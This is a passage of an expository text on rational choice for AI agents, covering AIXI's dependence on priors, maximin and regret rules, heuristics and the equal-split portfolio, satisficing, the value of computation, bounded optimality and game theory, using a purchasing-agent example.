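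Leike and Hutter give a second construction, the *indifference prior*, for an agent with a fixed lifetime. They build a universal machine that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. If the purchasing agent places one order a month for a year, the labels "A" and "B" can be swapped or left alone each month in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways. The agent's actions then have no effect on the probabilities of what it will observe, so every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime and an agent that lived longer would need a new machine.

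### What happens to the objective standard

Shane Legg and Hutter had used the same kind of prior to define a universal measure of intelligence. A policy's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each weighted by the environment's prior probability. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same prior as the measure. But Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. One can also choose the measure's prior so that a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

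*Pareto optimality* does not depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this condition, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

The proof compares any policy with a rival that does better in some environment. The two policies must act differently in some situation. Some computable environment leads to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it does anything else. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not dominate the first policy. A purchasing agent that gives its owner's whole budget to a stranger is therefore Pareto optimal, because in some computable environment doing so earns the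 maximum reward for the rest of time.

Accepting only machines that are easy to translate to and from some reference machine would not clearly exclude the dogmatic machine in the example. Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs no more than seven extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. Translation the other way takes more bits, mostly to describe the reference machine and the policy, but a policy such as "always order from A" is short. Somebody would also have to choose the reference machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), still treats the search for a natural machine as an open problem.

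More exploration would also help, since an agent that tries supplier B will find out whether the threat was real. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent, BayesExp, that explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible, whichever machine defines its prior. But BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet this performance standard by falling into a trap, because once nothing it does makes any difference, all its actions are optimal. Exploration is much safer in environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake. Leike and Hutter note that in one class of such environments, an agent like AIXI does learn to act optimally if its planning horizon is long enough.

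These constructions are deliberately adversarial, so they do not show that a typical prior is as bad. But they do rule out AIXI as a single objective measure of rational behaviour, and Leike and Hutter call it a relative theory of intelligence. The dogmatic agent reasons correctly, since obedience has the highest expected reward given its beliefs. Calling it irrational requires a standard for reasonable beliefs, and neither consistency nor assigning nonzero probability to every computable environment provides one. This dependence on the prior remains a problem for work that extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and meet copies of themselves, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

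### Choosing when no probability deserves trust

If an agent has no good reason to settle on one prior, it can use several. One rule for doing so is *maximin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. The agent calculates each action's expected utility under every prior it considers reasonable, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. If it cannot rule out any prior, the rule becomes *maximin*, and the agent picks the action with the best worst-case outcome.

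Under *minimax regret*, a rule that goes back to Savage, the agent picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state.

Suppose the purchasing agent has to choose between a local supplier and an overseas one whose goods come through a port that may close. The agent has no idea how likely a closure is.

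| | Port stays open | Port closes | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local supplier | 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Overseas supplier | 150 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Under maximin, the agent chooses the local supplier, which guarantees 60. Under minimax regret, it chooses the overseas one, because it could miss out on 90 by buying locally but at most 20 by buying overseas.

Even a rough range for the probability of closure can remove the disagreement. If the owner is sure that the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the overseas supplier has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 40 = 95, so an agent that uses maximin expected utility also buys overseas. It would choose the local supplier only if the range included probabilities above about 0.82.

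Both rules have well-known faults. Maximin ignores everything except each option's worst case, so the agent would still buy locally if the overseas supplier offered a million with the port open and 59 with it closed. Under minimax regret, an option the agent doesn't take can change which one it does take. Suppose the agent could also buy up scarce parts, which would be worth 140 if the port closed and 0 if it stayed open. The overseas supplier's largest regret rises to 100, while the local supplier's is still 90. The agent therefore switches to the local supplier, although neither supplier's payoffs have changed. It doesn't buy the scarce parts, because their largest regret is 150.

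An agent using either rule must still judge which possibilities to consider. The rules work in the table because it has only two columns. If an agent applied maximin to every computable environment, every policy would have the same worst case, because one of those environments gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. Under minimax regret, any policy with a definite first action would have the maximum possible regret, because some environment gives the lowest reward forever after that action and the highest after any other.

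### Why a simple rule can do better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer takes almost the opposite approach to AIXI. He studies *heuristics*, rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information, and argues that they often work better than elaborate calculation in the environments where people use them. On this view, known as *ecological rationality*, whether a rule is rational depends on how well it fits the environment, so a rule that works well in one environment can be foolish in another.

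The main argument for it comes from statistics. The average squared error of a prediction has two parts that the method of prediction can influence:

average squared error = bias² + variance

A method's error comes from bias, variance and random noise. *Bias* is how far off the method is on average. *Variance* is how much its answer would change from one sample of data to another. No method can remove the random noise. A flexible method usually has little bias, but it also fits accidents in the data, which increases its variance.

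For example, suppose a supplier delivers with a true probability of 0.6 and the agent wants to estimate this from ten past orders. The observed frequency is an unbiased estimate, so its average squared error equals its variance, which is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. An agent that ignores the data and always guesses 0.7 has a bias of 0.1 and no variance, so its average squared error is 0.01. The fixed guess has the lower average squared error until the agent has records of more than 24 orders.

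Bias helps an agent only when it suits the agent's environment. The guess of 0.7 works here because it happens to be close to the supplier's true rate. If the true rate were 0.3, the guess would have an error of 0.16, compared with 0.021 for the observed frequency.

Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton concluded in 2009 that a mind can do better with a collection of biased, specialised heuristics than with one general method. In support of this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* reports that two simple heuristics predicted new cases better than linear regression (the standard way to fit a weighted sum of factors to data) on many datasets, especially when there were few cases to learn from. One, Tallying, counts the reasons for and against. The other, Take-the-best, uses only the most reliable reason that distinguishes the options.

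The entry also notes that bias and variance add up in this way only when the penalty for an error is the square of its size. If every wrong answer carries the same penalty, however far off it is, they combine differently.

### Fourteen optimisers against an equal split

Investment is a good test of simple rules, because the theory of the optimal portfolio is well developed and data are plentiful. In Harry Markowitz's 1952 model, an investor estimates each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how the assets' returns move together. The model gives the portfolio with the best balance between return and risk. The simple alternative is to put 1/N of the money into each of N assets, which requires no estimates.

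*Optimal versus naive diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this equal split with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns. No model was consistently better than the equal split on return relative to risk, the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required.

The 2006 draft, *1/N*, describes the test. Each month, a model used the previous 60 or 120 months of data to choose a portfolio, which then earned the following month's return. The main measure was the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the riskless rate divided by its standard deviation, so a higher ratio means more return for the same risk.

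On two datasets, Markowitz's optimisation model beat an equal split when it used returns from the whole period, but did worse when the portfolio was chosen in advance. For American stock market sectors, the model's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.38 with hindsight and 0.08 without it, compared with 0.19 for the equal split. For a set of international stock indexes, its ratio was 0.21 with hindsight and −0.07 without it, compared with 0.13 for the equal split.

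DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure with an example of two assets. Both have a true expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns move almost perfectly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the model's optimal portfolio has 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means selling borrowed shares of the second to buy more of the first.

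Larger portfolios need more estimates. With 25 assets there are 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances to estimate, and with 50 assets there are 50 and 1,275. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's model would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data. Most of the model's poor performance came from errors in the expected returns.

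Several of the 14 models were designed to allow for such errors, as a careful Bayesian would. One of them, the Bayes-Stein model, pulls all the estimated returns towards a common value, which should prevent extreme bets. It did only slightly better than Markowitz's original model, because it still relied too heavily on the estimates. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split on only one dataset, which contained three assets, and the difference was not statistically significant.

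### Later replies

DeMiguel and colleagues recommended the equal split only as a benchmark, and other researchers have disagreed about what its results show. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the optimised portfolios' poor results to the short windows, which often produce implausible expectations about returns. It reports that optimised portfolios beat the equal split when the investor estimates returns from longer periods, or even makes simple but plausible assumptions about them.

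Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat the equal split consistently. But with a 120-month window, the original strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5. Gelmini and Uberti think more volatile markets are probably the reason. Some of the 19 results may be due to luck, because the tests used a 10% significance level.

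They also let the models use all earlier data instead of only the last ten years, and the results partly support Kritzman and colleagues. On the American industry portfolios, the Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's model rose from 0.06 to 0.39, well above the equal split's 0.22. But on the stock market sectors, the model stayed far behind the equal split, at 0.12 against 0.22.

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why the equal split is hard to beat. They prove that it becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives all the assets and the remaining risks cancel out across a large portfolio. With few assets, an investor can do better by combining the equal split with a portfolio based on estimates.

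This result makes the dispute between simple rules and expected utility look smaller. An investor who believed that all the assets had the same expected return, risk and correlations would maximise expected utility by splitting the money equally. The simple rule therefore acts as a strong prior that the assets are alike, and it succeeds when this prior is roughly true. An investor who uses it does not have to estimate hundreds of quantities, but still needs some reason to believe the prior.

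## Acting well with limited time and computing power

An agent can have a good model of its environment and still be unable to work out in time what to do, like the purchasing agent that had to choose among five suppliers for each of 40 parts.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations of expected utility theory in any but the simplest choices, or that they could. He proposed treating an agent's limited ability to calculate as one of its constraints. An animal's speed of calculation limits which actions are open to it, just as its top speed of movement does.

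### Satisficing

Simon instead divided outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. The agent takes the first option it finds whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This rule became known as *satisficing*, and the threshold for a satisfactory outcome is the agent's *aspiration level*.

Simon gives the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. This rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replies that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse the first before seeing the second. Sorting prices into acceptable and unacceptable may also be a fair approximation if money above the threshold matters much less to the seller than money below it.

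The rule can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that a sequence of 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, has about 10^24 legal variations. In two such positions, he searched only for a move that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replied, and he had to examine fewer than 100 variations each time. The rule would save less work in a game where few winning positions were *clearly* winning, because the player would have to search much further to recognise one.

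A satisficing agent may also find nothing that meets its threshold, or aspiration level. Simon suggested that this level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find and rises when they are easy to find. An agent can have several thresholds, such as a maximum price and a minimum standard of working conditions, without needing to know how much one is worth in terms of the other.

In an appendix, Simon shows how high the threshold should be. The best acceptance price on any day equals the sale price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offer, provided the seller sets the best acceptance prices from then on. For example, suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, any price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller has to sell by the third day. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, which brings in $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price for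 the second day is $15,000. Half the offers on the second day are above that, and these average $17,500. The expected price from the second day onwards is therefore 0.5 × 17,500 + 0.5 × 15,000 = $16,250, which is the acceptance price for the first day.

A seller who does this is still maximising expected utility, and needs to know the distribution of offers on every later day. Simon thought that real sellers start with a high price, watch what offers come in, and adjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality explains that many economists nevertheless came to treat it as ordinary maximisation with extra constraints. Simon had already objected that an agent generally doesn't know what finding better options would require, or how to weigh that against the benefit.

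AI researchers have more reason to look for an optimum, because they design the agent and can measure how fast its hardware is. They still have to decide what should be optimal.

### A chess program and its clock

Russell and Subramanian compare four definitions of rationality: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality. These definitions are easiest to tell apart when applied to a program that plays tournament chess against grandmasters on an ordinary personal computer.

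*Perfect rationality* means choosing the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, as if thinking took no time. A perfectly rational chess program would always play the move that maximised its expected score against these opponents. No program on this computer can do this, because working out the move uses up time on its clock.

*Calculative rationality* is easier to achieve. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the move that would have been best when it started computing. A chess program can do this using only the rules of the game, by searching every line of play to the end. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program might take 10^50 times too long. In a timed game, it would run out of time on its first difficult move.

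Russell and Subramanian believe that much of AI had aimed at this second standard. Researchers designed programs that would find the right answer given unlimited time, then looked for ways to speed them up. The two suspect, but say they cannot prove, that such programs are often a bad starting point for building one that plays well under a time limit.

Under *metalevel rationality*, a program carries out whichever series of computations gives the best result for each move, after accounting for the time they take. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality in 1971. A program that met this standard would spend little time on an obvious recapture and leave more for a difficult sacrifice. To do that, it must determine the value of a computation before performing it.

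### The value of a computation

Thinking is worthwhile when it might change what the agent does. Suppose the best move the chess program has found so far is worth 10 points. Another move is worth either 4 or 14, with equal probability, and a deeper search would reveal which. The second move is worth 9 on average, so without the search the program plays the first.

If the search shows the second move is worth 14, the program switches to it. If the search shows 4, the program stays with the move worth 10. The expected result after searching is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, which is 2 more than without searching. The program should therefore search if the time it would use is worth less than 2.

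If the agent must act straight after a computation *c*, the general formula is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

VOC stands for *value of computation*. U(a | b) is the expected utility of action *a* given the agent's present beliefs *b*, and b′ is its beliefs after the computation. The agent doesn't yet know b′, so it averages over the possibilities. If the second move had been worth either 4 or 9, the search would have removed just as much uncertainty about that move's value, but the VOC would have been 0 minus the cost, because the program would play the first move either way.

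*Rational metareasoning*, the theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built on this idea around 1990, treats computations as actions that an agent chooses for their expected benefit. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) relates it to the older theory of how much information is worth. Here the information comes from the agent's own thinking, as when the chess program's search works out what already follows from the rules and the position. Standard expected utility theory does not allow for such discoveries, because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Leonard Savage pointed out that, under this assumption, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

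The formula above is *myopic* because it assumes that the agent stops after one computation, which can make the agent stop too early. Suppose the second move is worth 4, plus 4 for each of two attacks that works, one on the king's side and one on the queen's side. Each attack has an even chance of working. If the program checks only one attack and it works, the move is worth 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 on average, no better than the move the program already has. Checking one attack is therefore worth nothing by itself. But both attacks work a quarter of the time, making the move worth 12, so a program that checks the second attack whenever the first works gains 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on average. It needs the second check only half the time, so the plan is worthwhile if the time each check takes is worth less than a third of a point.

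The full definition of a computation's value, which *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) takes from Russell and Wefald, assumes that the agent will choose all its later computations optimally. The agent stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value. This value generally takes too long to calculate, so researchers use approximations such as the myopic one.

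Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer face a similar choice. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory to them, and contrasts a driver who has to react quickly to a sudden obstacle with someone choosing a retirement plan. Suppose a correct answer is worth €1, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) cost €0.05 in computing and waiting. On an easy question, the reasoning might raise the chance of a correct answer from 98% to 99%, which is worth €0.01 and doesn't cover its cost. On a harder question, it might raise the chance from 30% to 70%, for a net gain of €0.35. On a question that is much too hard for the model, it might raise the chance only from 2% to 3%, so the model should answer at once or admit that it doesn't know. A model deciding how long to think therefore has to estimate in advance how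 much further thought would improve its answer, because the difficulty of the question is a poor guide.

### Reasoning about reasoning

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. In the first chess example, the program had to identify the second move, estimate that it was worth either 4 or 14, and calculate the average. If this took time worth 3 points, the program would have done better to play the first move immediately. It could have avoided the loss by first estimating whether these steps were worth the time, but that estimate would also have taken time, as would deciding whether to make it, and so on.

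Savage suspected that any theory that accounted for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. The more pressing problem in practice is that deciding what to think about also takes computation. Choosing the best series of computations for a chess move is usually harder than choosing the move, because there are far more possible searches than moves. A metalevel rational program therefore fails for much the same reason as a perfectly rational one, since it also has to find an optimum instantly, in this case the best way of thinking.

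A practical program stops the regress by using a rule that takes little computation at some level, without reasoning about whether to use it. Chess programs, for example, have long used simple rules to limit how far ahead they look. A designer can also do the heavy computation beforehand. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes reasoning as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and each computation carries a penalty. When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of the best action it knows. A policy for this process is a rule for what to think about next, which the agent can learn in advance and then apply with little computation. A developer does something similar with a language model by subtracting a small penalty per token from its reward in training, so that it learns roughly when more reasoning is worthwhile.

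In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) describe how software that chooses a learning method for a dataset deals with limited time. Testing a candidate method means training it, which may use up much of the available time. One tool, auto-sklearn, starts with methods that did well on earlier datasets. Another, ML-Plan, decides when to stop looking for new candidates and compare the most promising ones more carefully. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools do any of this in a provably optimal way.

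These rules are sensible, but the theory of metalevel rationality cannot explain why an agent should use them. Judged one decision at a time, a simple rule for directing a search is a mistake whenever another search would have found a better move. The rule is better only over many decisions, where the time it saves outweighs the harm from its mistakes.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian therefore propose to judge whole programs. An agent is *bounded optimal* if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that its machine can run. They define the best program as

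l_opt = arg max V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of possible environments with their probabilities. V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, follows the best of all possible policies, even if no program on M could carry it out in time.

If the chess computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the highest expected score under tournament conditions, which makes it bounded optimal. Russell and Subramanian, who make this argument, don't identify such a program.

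This avoids the regress, because the program doesn't have to check during the game that its own way of reasoning is a good one. A designer still has to find the program in limited time, but can work on it for months before the tournament, and one good program will play thousands of games.

Some philosophers would object to lowering the standard at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains that they regard an ideal reasoner as a simplification that real cases approximate, like a frictionless surface in physics. An ideal reasoner's beliefs would be consistent, but the philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that nobody can fully check even 140 independent beliefs for consistency, since they can be true or false in about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations. A defender of the ideal can reply that people who check more of their beliefs are still more rational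 than people who check fewer.

When an agent has limited time, following the ideal procedure more closely can make the result worse. A chess program that searches twice as many positions for each move is more like the perfect player, but it may run out of time and lose a game it was winning. The perfect player's method is therefore a bad model to imitate, though its score is still a useful upper limit.

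### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Nobody can search through 2^(2^26) programs, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a much simpler machine, which sorts mail into bins by postcode. It has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine must sort the current one using the most accurate answer it has so far, or reject it if it has none.

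If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will come, it should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but every second of running time carries a fixed penalty, it should run the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting its total penalty. In both cases a single network is enough.

An uncertain deadline changes this. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. A fast network takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The fast network finishes in time with probability 0.9 and the slow one with probability 0.6, so either network alone sorts 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of letters correctly. If the machine runs the fast network first and then the slow one, it has only the fast network's answer if the next letter arrives between 1 and 5 seconds,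 and it has the slow network's answer if the letter arrives later. It then sorts 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 69% of letters correctly.

Russell and Subramanian simulated 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for *t* seconds had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). Even if the machine always runs the networks in order of accuracy, there are 2^40 sequences, or about a trillion. Their algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of networks times their total running time, which here is 40² × 820, or about 1.3 million. When letters arrived at an average of six a minute, which was the best rate for the machine, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew as the gaps between letters became less regular.

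The designer may also have to estimate how accurate the networks are. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned network is within ε of the best network with the same running time, and each estimate of accuracy is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

These proofs show only that a program is optimal within a small class that the designers chose, namely programs that run such networks one after another. Another program for the same chip might do better by combining the networks' answers, or by starting the slow network from where the fast one stopped.

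### Optimal up to a constant factor

The exact optimum also depends on every detail of the machine. Computer scientists have long avoided a similar problem when comparing algorithms by ignoring constant factors, so a sorting method doesn't count as fundamentally better just because it is twice as fast. Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. They call a program *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is a fixed number *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine *k* times faster does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. They judge a program by its result in the worst environment at each level of complexity.

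A single program can meet this weaker standard whatever the deadline. Suppose the designer has the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8, … seconds. The universal program runs them in that order. To compete with a program that answers after 5 seconds, it has to finish the one designed for 8 seconds. Running all four programs takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. On a machine four times faster, this takes at most 3.75 seconds, less than the original 5.

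A machine four times faster is enough for every deadline. For a deadline *t*, the smallest power of two that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*. The earlier programs together take less time than the program that runs for that long, so the total is less than 4*t*. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, and the worst of them needs a machine *k* times faster, the universal program needs one 4*k* times faster.

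The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. In the mail sorter, it stops when the next letter arrives. If every second of delay makes the result less valuable and no signal marks a deadline, the designer has to specify how good an answer must be for the program to accept it, as with Simon's aspiration level.

The definition would allow a factor of a million, even though a factor of four could easily decide a chess tournament. But it separates programs that need only faster hardware from programs that would still fail after any realistic improvement in hardware, such as the one that searches every game to the end.

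### Putting a price on leaving the default

Bounded optimality requires a precise description of the machine. In 2013, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun set out a more abstract model, *information-theoretic bounded rationality*, which doesn't track individual computations. The agent starts from a *base distribution* p₀, the probability that it would choose each action without deliberating, and incurs a penalty for moving away from this distribution.

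The *KL divergence* measures how far a distribution p is from p₀:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a)), over all actions *a*

It is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. The agent chooses p to maximise

F(p) = Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

The first term is expected utility. The second is the cost of deliberation, and the number β sets how cheap deliberation is. To find the best p, define

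p\*(a) = p₀(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) e^(βU(a))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the divergence between p and p\* gives KL(p‖p\*) = ln Z − βF(p), and therefore

F(p) = (ln Z − KL(p‖p\*)) / β

Z doesn't depend on p, so F is highest when KL(p‖p\*) is 0, that is, when p = p\*. The agent should therefore choose each action a with probability proportional to p₀(a)e^(βU(a)).

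Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0. The table gives the probability that the agent chooses A, first with a base distribution that is evenly split between the two actions, then with one that gives A a probability of 10%.

| | A starts at 50% | A starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 23% |
| β = 5 | 99.3% | 94% |

If the base distribution gives A and B equal probability, the odds of A to B are e¹ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, when β = 1. When β = 5, they are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. As β grows, the agent approaches an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, provided that its base distribution gives the best action some probability. When β = 0, the agent follows its base distribution.

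The scale of the utilities now matters, unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Multiplying all the utilities by five affects the agent's choices in the same way as multiplying β by five, so a β of 1 is meaningful only relative to a chosen scale.

The KL cost describes some ways of deciding quite well. Suppose an agent draws actions at random from its base distribution until it accepts one, always accepting A and accepting B with probability e^(−β). Its choices then follow Ortega and Braun's rule exactly. With β = 5, it needs about 2 draws on average if A and B are equally likely in the base distribution, but about 9.4 if A has a base probability of only 10%, because A then comes up less often.

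The formula describes chess much less well. If a position has 30 legal moves and the base distribution treats them equally, choosing one with certainty has a KL divergence of ln 30, or about 3.4 nats, whether the move is an obvious recapture or the result of an hour's analysis. The formula measures how far the agent's behaviour moves from its default, which may not match how much work the agent did to choose the move. AI developers also use the same penalty to stop an agent from pursuing a flawed objective too far.

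### Explaining people's shortcuts

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use optimality under limits to explain how people think. In their method, *resource-rational analysis*, researchers first state the problem that a mental process solves. They then specify which strategies the brain could use and how much time and computation each would take. From these, they work out which strategy best balances good results against the resources used, and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researchers revise their assumptions about the problem or the brain and try again.

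Resource-rational analysis is close to bounded optimality, but the designer of a mail sorter knows the machine and looks for the best program, while a psychologist sees some of the program's behaviour and has to infer the machine. Resource-rational analysis needs more assumptions about the steps of a person's thinking than Ortega and Braun's model does, but these assumptions also make it possible to predict which mistakes people will make.

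One application concerns *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they think of. Suppose someone's first guess is 16 units too low, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. They lose 1 point for each unit of error and 1.5 points for each round of thought. The first three rounds are worthwhile because they reduce the error by 8, 4 and 2 units. A fourth would reduce it by only 1, so the person should stop while still 2 units too low. If they lose 3 points per round instead, they should stop after two rounds, 4 units too low. We would therefore expect someone who makes good use of limited time to be biased towards their first guess, and more so when time is more valuable.

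### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

Critics can reply that such explanations are too easy to construct. If a person's estimate is bad, the theorist can say that a better one would have taken too much time or effort. In the extreme case, a machine that can run only one program is bounded optimal whatever it does. This resembles the earlier point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but now the theorist can adjust the limits as well as the utilities.

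In Ortega and Braun's model, different starting habits and amounts of deliberation can explain the same choices equally well. Suppose an agent chooses A 73% of the time, and A is worth 1 more than B. The agent may have started from an even split and deliberated with β = 1. It may have started at 73% and not deliberated at all (β = 0). Or it may have had a strong habit of choosing B, starting from only 10% for A, and deliberated hard (β ≈ 3.2). Any choice probabilities fit the model if one takes them as the base distribution and sets β to 0.

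A second observation can distinguish between the explanations if the theorist keeps β and the base distribution fixed. If A becomes worth 2 more than B, the first explanation predicts that the agent will choose A 88% of the time, the second predicts 73% again, and the third predicts 98.5%.

Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues ran a test of this sort on anchoring in 2018. They varied the penalties for time and for errors separately, and let people spend as long as they liked on each estimate. People adjusted their first guesses less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, as the theory predicts. The results could have contradicted that prediction, so the theory doesn't accommodate every possible outcome. The experiments still don't show that people used the best strategy available to a human brain, since nobody has a list of the strategies that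 a brain can run.

The objection is weaker for an engineered agent. The designers of a mail sorter can time its networks and measure their accuracy before they decide which program would be best. If the machine then runs a single network when a sequence of them would sort 7% better on the same chip, it is not bounded optimal, and nobody can excuse it by assuming a slower chip.

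## Acting among other rational agents

When the outcome of an agent's action depends on what another agent does, calculating the action's expected utility involves estimating how likely the other agent is to make each choice, and the other agent may be making the same calculation. The purchasing agent and the rival factory from the first section are in this position, because the risky supplier delivers less often if both order from it.

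The table gives the expected value for each factory, with the purchasing agent's first.

| | Rival: reliable supplier | Rival: risky supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: reliable supplier | 90, 90 | 90, 96 |
| Agent: risky supplier | 96, 90 | 80, 80 |

Let q be the probability that the rival orders from the risky supplier. For the purchasing agent, the reliable supplier is worth 90 and the risky one 96(1 − q) + 80q = 96 − 16q, so it should choose the risky one if q is below 0.375. Estimating q is hard because acting on an estimate can make it wrong, whereas expecting a port to stay open doesn't make it close. If both agents run the same software and estimate q at 0.2, both order from the risky supplier, so the true value was 1. If both estimate it at 0.5, both order from the reliable supplier, so the true value was 0.

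The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), thinks that games need no special concept of rationality. On this view, other agents' actions are facts about an uncertain world, and their utilities and rationality are evidence about what they will do. Game theorists have worked out how much an agent can infer from this evidence.

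### What rationality rules out

One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A rational player never chooses a strictly dominated action, and she needs to know only her own payoffs to avoid one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the following game, with Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
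| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

For Bob, left is better than right in every row. Ann can't rule out anything yet, because bottom is her best choice if Bob plays right. But if she believes that Bob is rational, she can rule out right, and then top is always better than bottom. If Bob believes that Ann has reasoned this way, he can rule out bottom. The elimination stops there, with four outcomes left. In two of them, Ann and Bob fail to coordinate and get 1 each instead of 3.

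Each round of elimination needs another layer of belief. Players have *common belief in rationality* if they all believe that everyone is rational, all believe that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Rational players who share this belief and know the payoffs choose only actions that survive every round.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, started from the reasons a player could give for an action. A *best response* is an action with the highest expected utility given what the player believes the others will do. An action is *rationalisable* if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent's action, each action the player thinks the opponent might take is a best response to some belief the opponent might hold, and so on indefinitely. With two players, these are the same actions that survive repeated elimination of dominated actions, provided the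 elimination also removes actions dominated by a random mixture of others.

A simplified version of Bernheim's example shows how much this allows. Player A's payoff comes first.

| | B: left | B: centre | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| A: middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| A: bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

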